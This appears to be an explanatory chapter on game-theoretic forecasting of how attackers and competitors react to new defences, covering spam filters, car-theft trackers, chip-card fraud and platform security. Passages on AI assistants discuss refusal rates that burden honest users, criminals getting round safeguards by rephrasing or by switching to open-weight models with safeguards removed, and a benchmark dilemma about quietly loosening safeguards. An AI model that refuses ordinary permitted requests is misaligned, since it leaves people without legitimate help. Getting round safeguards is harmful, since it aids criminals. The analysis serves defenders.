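*A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2022) treats repeated queries to a machine-learning service as a signalling game. The service answers each query with a prediction and an explanation of it. Only the user knows whether he is honest or is collecting explanations to attack the model, and the service tries to infer which from his behaviour. It estimates the probability, π, that he is honest, and decides how much noise to add to each explanation and when to block him.

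In the equilibrium that Kumari and colleagues look for, a malicious user begins by sending the same sort of queries as an honest one. While he does, his queries reveal nothing about his type, so π, the service's estimate of the probability that he is honest, doesn't change. He may start attacking once the explanations are informative enough to reach a lower cut-off, and the service blocks him if they reach an upper one. Both cut-offs depend on π. Once he has revealed that he is malicious, π drops to zero and stays there.

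If 99% of users are honest and the rest are attackers who imitate them perfectly, a user who has made a thousand harmless queries is still 99% likely to be honest. A clean record is informative only if some attackers would have stopped imitating honest users by then. If half of them would have, a user with a clean record is about 99.5% likely to be honest. Honest users also get the same noisy explanations as the attackers who imitate them.

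The model is purely theoretical, and it omits the most important cost here, that of wrongly blocking an honest user. In its payoffs, such a block harms neither the user nor the service, so a company that took its cut-off from the model would block people too readily. The company should add the cost of a wrongful block, $10 in the account-filter example, before setting its cut-off.

### Refusals by AI assistants

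A company that runs an AI assistant has the same difficulty with dangerous requests. If the assistant refuses a chemistry student's question, she may rephrase it, explain why she is asking, or take it to another assistant. Someone trying to get past the safeguards may also rephrase and claim a good reason for asking. If the company treats repeated attempts as a sign of an attack, it will penalise honest users who rephrase or explain their questions.

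Anthropic reported in 2025 that its constitutional classifiers, which screen both requests and answers against written rules about harmful content, increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor. The first figure excludes requests the model would have refused anyway and the second doesn't, so the improvement is at least as large as it seems. In ten million requests, the figures amount to 38,000 and 5,000 refusals. Neither figure measures how many people rephrased their question, gave up or cancelled a subscription.

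An average can also hide the fact that a few people are refused often. If those 5,000 refusals are spread over millions of users, hardly anyone will see two, but if they all fall on 500 people who test computer systems for weaknesses, those people will see an average of ten each, and the assistant may become useless for their work. The company should therefore estimate f and l separately for professions whose legitimate requests resemble attacks.

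In 2026, AI companies began refusing advanced cybersecurity requests from the public while giving vetted users wider access. Vetting can separate honest from malicious users even when their requests look alike, provided that honest people can pass it much more easily. Suppose wider access is worth $1,000 to a security tester, who can prove her identity and employment with $100 worth of effort. It is worth $3,000 to a criminal, but setting up a convincing false company would cost him $5,000, so she applies and he doesn't. Vetting no longer separates them if he can buy a vetted user's password for $2,000.

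Vetting also imposes a social burden. A student who is learning the same skills might gain $200 from access but need $400 worth of time to document a good reason for it, because she has no employer to vouch for her. She won't apply, so the company won't see a refusal or a complaint. To estimate how many people are like her, it would have to ask users who never started an application.

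## Predicting where attacks move when other companies can be attacked too

A spammer who can't get accounts at one e-mail provider can try another. Whether he does depends partly on whether he tailors his attack to one company or sends the same attack to many. Buying phone numbers just old enough to pass one provider's account filter is a tailored attack, while sending an unchanged spam template to every address on a list is a generic one. A tailored attack takes time and money that the attacker could spend elsewhere, so he compares targets. Sending a generic attack to one more company takes almost no extra time or money, so the attacker instead decides how much effort to put into a version that works on most companies.

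### Choosing between targets

Suppose an attacker has time to attack only one company. Let s be the chance that an attack there succeeds, G what a success earns him, and C what an attempt costs. He moves from company 1 to company 2 if

s₂G₂ − C₂ − M > s₁G₁ − C₁,

where M is the cost of moving, such as learning how another filter works, spread over the attacks he expects to make there. If neither side is above zero, he stops.

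Until now the attacker preferred company 1, so his profit there must have been at least as large as the profit he could make at company 2. A new defence at company 1 therefore moves him to company 2 if it cuts his profit at company 1 by more than the old difference, provided that attacking company 2 would still be profitable.

In the account-filter example, a spammer makes $1.50 per account at the provider's old threshold of 0.9. Suppose an account at another provider would earn him $2.20 and cost $1.30, and moving would cost $0.30 per account. He would make $0.60 there, which is $0.90 less than at the first provider. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 cuts his profit at the first provider by $1, to $0.50, so he moves. A spammer who can buy existing accounts for $1.80 loses only $0.80 and still makes $0.70, so he stays.

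In the earlier forecast, which left out the other provider, the first spammer paid for older phone numbers at 0.8 and gave up only at 0.7. With the other provider included, the provider can get rid of him with fewer false positives, but the other provider receives his spam. The new forecast assumes the other provider leaves its filter unchanged, although it may well tighten the filter once the spam arrives.

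Attacks move from one target to another only if something connects the two, such as the attacker's limited time or a market in what he steals. A spammer with enough time and money to attack two email providers would already be attacking both, so a stricter filter at one would give him no reason to send more spam through the other.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, describes how a market can connect them. In his model, a thief steals a car if

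B(1 − P) − J × P ≥ C,

where B is the price that an illegal workshop pays for the car, P is the chance that he fails, J is his loss from going to prison, and C is the cost of finding and stealing the car. C rises as thieves steal more cars, because they take the easiest ones first. Thieves who move into a new area soon run out of easy targets, which limits displacement. But if a defence makes stolen cars scarce in one state, buyers look for parts in neighbouring states. B then rises there, and more theft pays even if no thief has moved. A stricter account filter could similarly raise the price of spam accounts at other providers.

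### One attack on many companies

Tong and colleagues model the generic attack as a multi-learner Stackelberg game. Several companies first train their models at the same time. Each model predicts a number from an input's features and their weights, θ. The attacker sees all the models, then creates one altered input and uses it against every company.

If β is the share of inputs that the attacker alters, each company wants to minimise

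β × (error on altered inputs) + (1 − β) × (error on unaltered inputs),

where an error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. As in the single-company game with squared errors, the attacker has a target prediction, z, and a cost of changing x to x′. He now minimises

sum over all companies of (θ·x′ − z)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where λ measures how expensive changes are. Setting the derivative to zero gives his best response:

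X\* = (λX + zΣθᵀ)(λI + Σθθᵀ)⁻¹.

Each row of X is one original input, the sums run over the companies, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. With only one feature, this becomes

x\* = (λx + zΣθ) / (λ + Σθ²).

Suppose several e-mail providers give new senders a trust score based on one feature, x, such as how many established contacts the sender seems to have. New senders start with x = 1 and deserve a score of 1, but a spammer among them wants a score of 3. If λ = 1 and every provider uses a weight of 1, his choice of x depends on how many providers he is trying to fool.

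| Providers | Altered feature (and score) | Total cost of the change | Cost per provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2.90 | 3.63 | 0.18 |

The attacker shifts the feature from 1 to 2 against one provider and from 1 to 2.6 against four, because he gains from all four with the same effort. A provider that estimates his effort only from what he could gain from its own customers will therefore underestimate the attack.

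One company's defence can also change the attack on the others even if no attacker moves to a different company. If one of the four providers halves the weight it gives the feature, the spammer raises the feature from 2.6 to about 2.7. His score at that provider falls to 1.35, while his score at the other three rises slightly. If the provider ignores the feature, the spammer has only three providers left to fool and lowers it to 2.5, which helps those three.

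To find the equilibrium, Tong and colleagues substitute the attacker's best response into each company's costs. This leaves a simultaneous game among the companies, but the matrix inverse makes it too hard to solve directly. They therefore replace each company's cost with a simpler upper bound. They prove that the simplified game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all n companies choose the weights that minimise

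‖Xθ − y‖² + [β(n + 1) / 2λ²] × ‖z − y‖² × (θ·θ)²,

where y stands for the true values. The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalises large weights, and the penalty grows with the number of companies. A company can solve this without knowing what the others have chosen, as long as they all have the same training data and the same estimates of β, λ and z.

In the trust-score example, suppose spammers alter half of all inputs. A single provider would choose a weight of 0.5, and four providers would each choose about 0.39. With four providers, a spammer raises the feature to about 3.5, but his score is only 1.4 instead of 2.6. Honest new senders are worse off because their scores fall from 1 to 0.39, but each provider's average squared error still drops from 1.28 to 0.26.

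Tong and colleagues tested the method with five simulated companies and one simulated attacker. They used quality scores for 1,599 wines, house prices for 506 areas of Boston, and 6,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, each scored from 0 to 10 for how dangerous it looked. The attacker tried to raise the wine scores by about 4 points, to add roughly $18,000 to house prices that averaged about $22,500, or to lower the malicious files' scores by about 5 points.

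The equilibrium models generally made smaller errors under attack than ordinary regression and its standard variants, lasso and ridge. Without attacks, lasso did better on the PDF files, and the equilibrium models lost their advantage on house prices. The method also worked when the companies guessed wrong about the attacker. In one wine test, they assumed that the attacker altered 80% of inputs, and their models were more robust than the alternatives whatever the real share was. On the PDF files, overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating him, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' tests with mild attacks.

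These experiments support preparing for an attacker, but they don't test whether it helps to take the other companies into account. Tong and colleagues compared their models only with models that ignored attackers, not with models designed for a single company under attack. The attacker in their game also can't tailor a version to one company or give up, so the game can't predict displacement. If spammers send a shared template, an analyst should check separately whether the new filter would make it worthwhile for them to write a special version for this provider or to stop targeting it.

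### Visible and hidden protection

Attackers can avoid protected targets when they can see which ones have the defence, but otherwise they have to treat every target as possibly protected.

Suppose a thief can sell a stolen car for $1,000, and finding and stealing one costs him $300. Some cars have a device that leads to certain arrest, which he values at −$9,000. If the device is visible, he steals one of the other cars. If it is hidden and a share g of cars have it, his expected profit from any car is

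1,000(1 − g) − 9,000g − 300 = 700 − 10,000g,

so he stops stealing altogether once more than 7% of cars have the device.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied a real device of this kind. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, with no outward sign that it is there, which the police switch on after a theft to find the vehicle. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that owners recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% overall. After the device arrived, car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. These are total declines, so other causes may have contributed. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year.

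Lojack buyers received less than 10% of the benefit, because thieves also stole fewer cars without Lojack. Some of that decline may have come from police removing thieves and the people who bought stolen cars from them, and not only from thieves' fear of picking the wrong car. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that no more than about 2% of cars in the American study had the device, which would not deter the thief in the example above. Police following the signals broke up 53 illegal workshops in Los Angeles, and the arrest rate for stolen cars with Lojack was three times as high as for others.

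In Mexico, thieves could find out which cars had the same device, Lojack, because Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated the effect from insurance records. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 22 a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. The programme still reduced thefts overall, but it left some owners in other states worse off.

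A filter resembles the Mexican programme more than the American one. A spammer whose sign-up fails loses a $1 phone number, whereas a thief who steals a car with Lojack risks prison. If each account earns the spammer $2.50, a hidden check has to stop 60% of his sign-ups before he gives up. He can also test each provider to learn which ones to avoid. A hidden check is more likely to deter him everywhere if failure makes him lose something he can't easily replace, or if several providers use it and he can't find out which.

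### Payment fraud after chip cards

When physical shops installed chip readers for payment cards, criminals had a good reason to target online shops instead, even though online shops had done nothing to cause this. A chip produces a new code for every purchase, which makes the card very hard to copy, but a stolen card number still works on many websites.

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports a survey of American card networks during the change to chip cards. Between 2015 and 2016, chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of the value of in-person card payments.

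| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +$0.40 billion |

Total fraud as a share of total card payments hardly changed, from 13.55 cents per $100 in 2015 to 13.46 cents in 2016, so someone who looked only at this figure would miss the shift.

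The table doesn't show how much fraud moved. Even if all of the in-person decline had moved to remote payments, another $0.40 billion of the remote increase would need a different explanation. But card fraud had been rising before 2015, and in-person fraud might have kept rising without chips, so chips may have prevented or displaced more than $0.77 billion. Growth in online shopping doesn't fully explain the remote increase, because remote fraud also rose as a share of remote payments. The survey counted only fraudulent payments that went through, so it can't show whether attackers tried more often or succeeded at a higher rate.

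British figures are just as difficult to interpret. Remote card fraud reached £409.4 million in 2017, well above its 2010 level. King (2019) attributes the rise partly to criminals moving away from cards protected by chip and PIN, and partly to the rapid growth of remote payments.

Later American data also cast doubt on how long the improvement lasted. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, calculated fraud rates for ordinary debit cards. On networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, losses to counterfeit cards fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person payments in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. On networks that traditionally used PINs, these losses rose from 3.2 to 4.4 cents and then fell to 1.7.

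Hayashi suggests that card skimming may explain part of the reversal. Criminals copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe and put it on a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip. The payment terminal can't read the chip, so it may accept the stripe instead. Losses from lost or stolen cards on the signature networks also nearly tripled, from 1.6 cents in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021. A forecast for the first year after a new defence should therefore account for attackers moving elsewhere, and one for the fifth year should also account for some of them coming back.

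### Crime that didn't move

In July 1994, after a terrorist attack on the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, the authorities put a 24-hour police guard on every Jewish institution in the city. The case is useful for studying car theft because the guards were posted for an unrelated reason. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell sharply where the police stood guard, with no appreciable effect outside that narrow area, so thieves apparently didn't just move to the next street.

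In *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined this result and drew attention to police moving from unprotected blocks to protected ones. If the unprotected blocks lost police, they are a poor guide to what would have happened on the protected blocks without the guards. An analyst has the same problem when comparing a company that installs a new filter with competitors that the filter may affect.

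The tracker studies also found that some crime stayed where it was or disappeared. Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other kinds of crime, so car thieves don't seem to have taken up burglary. In Mexico, Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves switched to other models of car. He thinks much of the theft there served buyers who wanted parts for a particular model, so other models would have been no use to those buyers.

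But displaced crime can also be hard to detect. In his 2008 draft, Gonzalez-Navarro pointed out that the Ford models with Lojack made up only 6.5% of car sales in the states where it was available. Even if every prevented theft had moved to other models in those states, each model's theft rate would have risen too little for him to detect. His estimate of the share of prevented thefts replaced by thefts in neighbouring states also fell from almost all in the draft to 18% in the published version, which covered a slightly shorter period and used a different statistical model.

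A defender therefore shouldn't assume that every attack it stops will move to another company, or that none will. Stolen card numbers work in many shops, so fraud with them can move easily. An attacker who has spent months learning how one bank approves loans may find no other target where that knowledge is as useful. The analyst can estimate how much of the attacker's equipment, skill and stolen data would still be useful at the next target, and include the cost of replacing the rest in M.

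### Moving to an AI model without safeguards

A company that offers an AI model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it publishes the model's parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, remove its safeguards and work unobserved. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

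If an open-weight model can already do what a criminal wants, a stricter safeguard on a closed model mainly changes which model he uses. He switches if the open-weight model's results, after the time and money spent setting it up, are worth more to him than continuing to look for a way around the safeguard. If only the newest closed model can do the job, he has to get past the safeguard, wait or give up.

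As an invented example, suppose a new closed model would help criminals commit 100 extra frauds a month, and a safeguard stops all of them. After four months, an open-weight model can do the same work. By then 30% of the criminals have lost interest or can't set it up, and the rest use it. Without the safeguard there would be 1,200 extra frauds in the first year. With it, there are none for four months and then 70 a month for eight months, or 560 in total. The safeguard therefore prevents 640 frauds, 400 of them during the delay. From its own records, the company would appear to have prevented all 1,200, because it can't see what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

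If an equally capable open-weight model had been available from the start, the safeguard would have prevented only 360 frauds. The same would be true if another company had offered an equally capable closed model without the safeguard, so the analyst should use the shortest delay among all the alternatives. The delay for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, may differ from four months.

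Some of the crimes prevented during the delay may only be postponed. The delay does more good if defenders use it to repair flaws. If a closed model can find a flaw four months before open-weight models do, software companies with early access have four months to repair it. Each new closed model gives them another head start, as long as the gap persists and the model's safeguards hold. If repairs usually take six months, criminals will still have about two months to exploit the flaw.

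Hidden monitoring of a closed model might catch some people who continue to use it, but it can't protect everyone the way Lojack did. American car thieves couldn't tell which cars were safe to steal, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer knows that its developer isn't monitoring him.

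## Predicting whether competitors copy the change or undercut it

When one e-mail provider makes its account filter stricter, some spammers and some of the honest customers it refuses move to other providers. A competitor might copy the filter, leave its own filter alone, or advertise easy sign-up to attract the refused customers. To predict which, the analyst needs to know whether the first provider's change makes a stricter filter more or less worthwhile for the competitor.

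### Complements and substitutes

The competitor's gain from tightening its own filter is roughly

gain = S − F,

where S is the harm from spam that a stricter filter would prevent, and F is the profit it would lose by refusing honest applicants. Suppose S is 2 and F is 3, in thousands of dollars a month (the figures are invented). Tightening would cost the competitor 1 overall, so it keeps its lenient filter.

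When the first provider tightens its filter, S rises because spammers move to the competitor. F also rises, because refused customers apply there too, and a filter that also treats new phone numbers as suspicious would turn many of them away again.

| | S | F | Competitor's gain from tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| After it, if mostly spammers move | 6 | 4 | 2 |
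| After it, if mostly customers move | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The competitor copies the change if mostly spammers move to it. If mostly customers do, it has more reason to stay lenient and might relax its filter further.

Two companies' actions are strategic complements if one company doing more gives the other a reason to do more, and strategic substitutes if it gives the other a reason to do less. Arce gives price competition as a standard example of complements, since a company can usually charge more when its rival does. Competition over how much to produce is the standard example of substitutes.

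To predict whether a competitor will copy a change or undercut it, the analyst takes a company's payoff from the more aggressive action minus its payoff from the less aggressive one. If this difference, Δ, rises when the rival acts more aggressively, the actions are complements, and if it falls, they are substitutes. This method, called monotone comparative statics, doesn't require finding an equilibrium or knowing who moves first. If a strict filter was already worthwhile for the competitor when the provider was lenient, and Δ rises when the provider becomes stricter, the strict filter is still worthwhile. The provider's change can therefore push the competitor towards a stricter filter but not away from one.

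To predict whether a competitor will copy the change, an analyst needs to estimate the competitor's gain from tightening its own filter, as well as whether the change raises or lowers that gain. If the change raises the gain from −5 to −2, the actions are complements, but the competitor would still lose by tightening, so it keeps its lenient filter.

### Two platforms, their users and hackers

Arce applies this method to two platforms, such as social networks, whose users benefit from one another's presence. Platform 1 monitors for intruders with probability p and platform 2 with probability q. These probabilities represent how intensively each platform defends itself. A share σ of users choose platform 1, and a share τ of hackers target it.

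Let v be what platform 1 has at stake, c its cost of monitoring, k the cost of attacking it and s its market share. The table gives the payoffs to platform 1, hackers and users, in that order, when users choose platform 1.

| | Hackers attack platform 1 | Hackers attack platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1 monitors** | v − c, −v − k, s | v − c, 0, s |
| **Platform 1 doesn't monitor** | −v, v − k, 0 | v, 0, s |

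Users' benefit equals the platform's market share, or zero if an attack succeeds. Hackers get nothing from attacking a platform that users haven't chosen. A matching table covers platform 2, with its own costs and a stake of w.

Monitoring gives platform 1 a payoff of v − c whether or not hackers attack it. Without monitoring, its average payoff is v(1 − 2τ). Platform 1 gets these payoffs only from the share σ of users who choose it, so the difference is

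Δ₁ = σ(2τv − c).

If v is 10 and c is 2, monitoring is worthwhile once more than 10% of hackers target platform 1. Above that level, gaining users makes monitoring even more worthwhile. In a more realistic variation of the model, monitoring detects only a share α of attacks, so the 2τv in the formula becomes 2ατv. A filter that misses half of all attacks is then worthwhile only if more than 20% of hackers target the platform.

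For users, the difference between choosing platform 1 and platform 2 is

Δ_U = s[1 − (1 − p)τ] − (1 − s)[1 − (1 − q)(1 − τ)].

Each term in square brackets is the probability that a platform avoids a successful attack. Δ_U rises with p and falls with q, so users favour the better defended platform.

Arce also concludes that the platforms' defences rise together. To show this, he assumes that users correctly predict each platform's market share and find both platforms equally attractive. He then works out how much p has to change when q changes for this to remain true:

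change in p / change in q = (1 − σ)(1 − τ) / (στ).

This ratio is always positive. Suppose each platform has half the users, but only a quarter of hackers target platform 1. If platform 2 raises its monitoring probability from 0.8 to 0.9, platform 1 has to raise its own from 0.4 to 0.7. Platform 1 needs the larger increase because monitoring protects users only when hackers attack, and they attack platform 1 less often.

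The calculation shows what platform 1 must do to keep its market share, but not whether it would want to. As Arce notes, q doesn't appear in platform 1's payoff. A better-defended rival can affect Δ₁ only indirectly, by changing where hackers and users go, and these two effects work in opposite directions.

Suppose again that v is 10 and c is 2. With half the users and 30% of the hackers, platform 1 gains 2 by monitoring. Platform 2 then improves its defence, which raises platform 1's share of hackers to 40%. If platform 1 keeps 45% of users, its gain from monitoring rises to 2.7, but if it keeps only 30%, the gain falls to 1.8. The two defences are therefore complements if the rival's improvement makes many hackers but few users switch platforms. An analyst who expects mainly users to switch shouldn't rely on Arce's conclusion.

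### When growth attracts attackers

The users that a better defence brings in can make a platform a more attractive target. To find out when this happens, we start from the hackers' payoff difference between attacking platform 1 and platform 2, as given in Arce's appendix:

Δ_H = σ(v − k₁ − 2vp) − (1 − σ)(w − k₂ − 2wq).

Each bracket is a hacker's expected profit from attacking a platform that users have chosen. As platform 1's share of users, σ, rises, Δ_H increases by the first bracket plus the second. Growth therefore attracts hackers if

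(v − k₁ − 2vp) + (w − k₂ − 2wq) > 0.

The condition printed in the main text mistakenly has a plus sign in front of 2wq. Suppose both platforms have 10 at stake and an attack on either costs 1.

| Monitoring probability at both platforms | Profit from an attack on either | Sum | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | Attracts hackers |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | −3 | −6 | Deters hackers |

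With the printed sign, the two monitoring terms would cancel and the sum would be 18 in every row. Growth would then seem to attract hackers no matter how well the platforms defended themselves.

Even when growth attracts hackers, a better defence may reduce attacks overall. Suppose two platforms each start with half the users and a monitoring probability of 0.3, and platform 1 raises its own to 0.4. An attack on platform 1 now earns 1, compared with 3 on platform 2. Platform 1 becomes the more attractive target only if it wins over more than half of platform 2's users, taking its share above 75%. Arce leaves open whether growth or better monitoring has the larger effect on attacks in general.

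The result at 0.6 depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that hackers have to attack one of the platforms. At 0.6 they lose money on both, and growth deters them only because they lose less by targeting a platform with few users. Real hackers could stop attacking. The second is that a hacker who is caught loses as much as a successful one gains, whereas a spammer loses only a phone number. If a hacker who fails loses only the cost of the attack, an attack earns 10(1 − p) − 1, and growth attracts hackers until the monitoring probability reaches 0.9.

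There is better evidence that attackers prefer large targets. Arce cites studies in which widely used website software was more likely to be compromised, and companies with high revenue suffered more attacks than smaller ones in the same industry. He found no evidence to the contrary. But these studies compare large targets with small ones, so they don't show whether companies that grew by improving their security then attracted more attacks.

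Nothing in this theoretical model is specific to machine learning. It fits a social network better than a bank, because a bank's customers gain little from one another.

### Free-riding on someone else's defence

Other models predict that one person's precautions make others less careful. Png, Tang and Wang (2006), in *Hackers, Users, Information Security*, consider people who use the same software and decide how much effort to put into patching it. A hacker decides how hard to attack them all. The chance that a user suffers a successful attack is

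α(f) × χ,

where α(f) falls as the user's own effort, f, increases, and χ measures how effective the hacker's effort is. If other users patch more, the hacker has less to gain and makes less effort, so χ falls. Suppose a patch would lower a user's α from 0.3 to 0.2, and a successful attack costs $100. The patch is worth $10 to the user if χ is 1 but only $4 if χ is 0.4, so a user who would spend $5 worth of time installing it no longer bothers. The users' efforts are therefore strategic substitutes, and each user free-rides on the others.

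The same reaction can undermine attempts to help users. Png and colleagues find that making patches easier to install improves overall security if patching was very difficult, but can reduce it if patching was already easy. *Information Security* (Png and Wang, 2009) compares helping users protect themselves with punishing attackers. It finds that, against targeted attacks, help works better for users who value security highly and punishment works better for those who value it less.

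As evidence for free-riding, Png and colleagues cite surveys of American home computer users. Between 2004 and 2005, the share with a properly configured firewall rose from 28% to 56%, while the share with antivirus software fell from 85% to 83%. They argue that these intermediate levels fit their model better than one in which either everybody takes precautions or nobody does. But the levels may be intermediate because some people find precautions easier than others do. The surveys didn't measure whether anyone became less careful because other people had become more careful.

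These users also don't compete for customers, so the model leaves out the most obvious reason for a company to copy its rival. Still, the reasoning applies to companies that receive the same generic attack. If one large provider's new filter makes a spam template unprofitable and the spammer gives up, every other provider benefits without spending anything. If the spammer moves to another provider, that provider has more reason to tighten its filter. To predict whether competitors will free-ride, a company therefore first has to predict whether attackers will quit or move.

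Arce describes a 2014 model by Garcia, Sun and Shen in which two platforms choose both their prices and their security over time. The model assumes that better security at one platform pushes hackers towards the other. If hackers care little about a platform's size, the larger platform can keep or extend its lead by spending more on security. If they care a lot, protecting the larger platform becomes expensive, and the smaller one can catch up with lower prices and better security. Each platform's defence harms its rival, so this isn't free-riding, but the model does show that a competitor may respond by cutting its price instead of adding a new filter.

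### Waiting for others to act

In some cases a company's defence is worth less if its competitors are unprotected, because an attack can spread from them. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of two airlines that each decide whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still at risk from bags transferred from the other airline, because it has no time to check them.

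In their example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of a bomb in one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb on to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000, and screening costs 185. They chose large probabilities to keep the arithmetic simple. Each cell gives the expected cost to airline 1, then to airline 2.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
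| **Airline 1 screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **Airline 1 doesn't screen** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

Airline 1 saves 15 by screening its bags if airline 2 screens too, but loses 5 if airline 2 doesn't. Each airline's screening helps the other and also gives it more reason to screen, so their decisions are complements, unlike in ordinary free-riding. When screening costs between 180 and 200, there are two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does. Below 180 both airlines screen whatever the other does, and above 200 neither does. Between those values, the analyst can't predict the outcome from the costs alone, because each airline's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

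Kunreuther and Heal contrast airline screening with vaccination. If everyone else is vaccinated against a disease that spreads only between people, a person doesn't need the vaccine, so vaccinations are substitutes. An airline still has a reason to screen when every other airline does, because its own passengers could bring a bomb.

E-mail providers could be in a similar position to the airlines. If hackers take over accounts at a poorly defended provider, they can send convincing messages to the owners' contacts at other providers, whose filters may trust a familiar address. The value of protection then depends on how many other companies are unprotected. Suppose the airline figures apply to a company, but ten unprotected companies could each pass an attack on to it with a probability of 10%. Protection against direct attacks would be worth only 200 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 70, because the company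 would probably suffer an attack from one of the others anyway. Screening is worth about 181 to an airline however many other airlines there are, because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag transfers only once.

Where a company is waiting for others to act, a small change can have a large effect. If screening costs airline 1 only 170, it will screen regardless of what airline 2 does. Airline 2, for which screening still costs 185, then saves 15 by following. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions under which some companies' actions tip others into following, when the companies have different costs and risks. A provider that hopes others will follow therefore has a reason to announce a change it might otherwise keep quiet.

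### AI companies' safeguards

When one AI company strictly refuses dangerous requests, its rivals may copy it so that their own models don't become the easiest to misuse. Or they may undercut it by refusing less, to gain the customers it turns away.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this choice among its 1,535 two-player dilemmas for testing language models. Two AI companies negotiate an informal standard for preventing abuse, then each decides whether to enforce strict safeguards or quietly loosen them. Each company does best if it alone loosens them, because it gains profitable customers while the other continues to block many criminals. The next best outcome is for both to be strict, followed by both loosening, and the worst is to be strict alone. The invented numbers below follow this order and show one company's monthly payoff.

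| | Rival is strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is strict** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company loosens** | 5 | 1 |

The company does better by loosening whatever its rival does, so the prediction is that both will loosen. The order of the payoffs doesn't determine whether their safeguards are complements or substitutes. With these numbers, being strict lowers the company's payoff by 2 if its rival is strict and by 1 if not, so the safeguards are substitutes. If being strict alone gave the company −3 instead of 0, being strict would lower its payoff by 4 when the rival loosened, and the safeguards would be complements. The company would still loosen in both cases.

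But this dilemma isn't evidence about how real companies rank these outcomes, because Cobben and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, write it to fit the prisoner's dilemma, which fixed the ranking in advance. On average, the model also labelled each risk involving several actors as a possible fit for about three types of game. Cobben and colleagues give adopting safe practices as an example of the stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. The airlines' choice has the same structure.

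The two games differ in whether a company gains by loosening while its rival stays strict. It gains if the extra customers are worth more than the lawsuits, regulation and lost trust that follow if criminals use its model. The dilemma assumes that they are. It also leaves out ordinary users, who prefer the safer company in Arce's model.

AI companies have stated in advance how they might respond to less careful rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Safeguards are complements under both policies, because each company may do less when its rivals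 do less.

Such a policy could also discourage a rival from loosening. Suppose the payoffs in the table apply each month for a year, and each company stays strict until it notices that the other has loosened, then loosens too. If both stay strict all year, each earns 36. A company that loosens at the start earns 5 a month until its rival notices and 1 a month after that, so it earns more than 36 only if the rival takes more than six months to notice. The policy works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but in the dilemma they loosen quietly.

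Outside evaluators could make this prediction easier if they report what they find. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having third-party evaluators embedded in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. A model that treats safeguards as strategic complements would predict this response, but so far OpenAI has only made a pledge. The pledge is easy to keep until an evaluator asks for access that the company would rather refuse, or finds a problem that would delay a release. OpenAI will have copied Anthropic's safeguard only if its evaluators get comparable access and keep it even when their findings would delay a release. Even then, both companies might be reacting to the same incidents or the same government pressure rather than to each other.

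## Combining the reactions, with a worked example

Most of the forecasts so far were for one reaction at a time, with the others held fixed, but the reactions affect one another. If the e-mail provider's stricter account filter sends spammers to a competitor, the competitor may tighten its own filter, and some of the spammers may then come back. Adding up separate forecasts would miss their return. An analyst can combine the reactions in four main ways.

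| Method | What it needs | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards | Every actor's options, payoffs and turn to move | Little, if there are few options | A small error in a payoff can reverse the forecast |
| Repeated retraining | New data after every release | Real attacks while the filter adjusts | The filter may settle on a poor rule, or never settle |
| Estimating the game by simulation | A simulator and a list of strategies | Thousands of runs for each combination | The list may leave out the strategy that matters |
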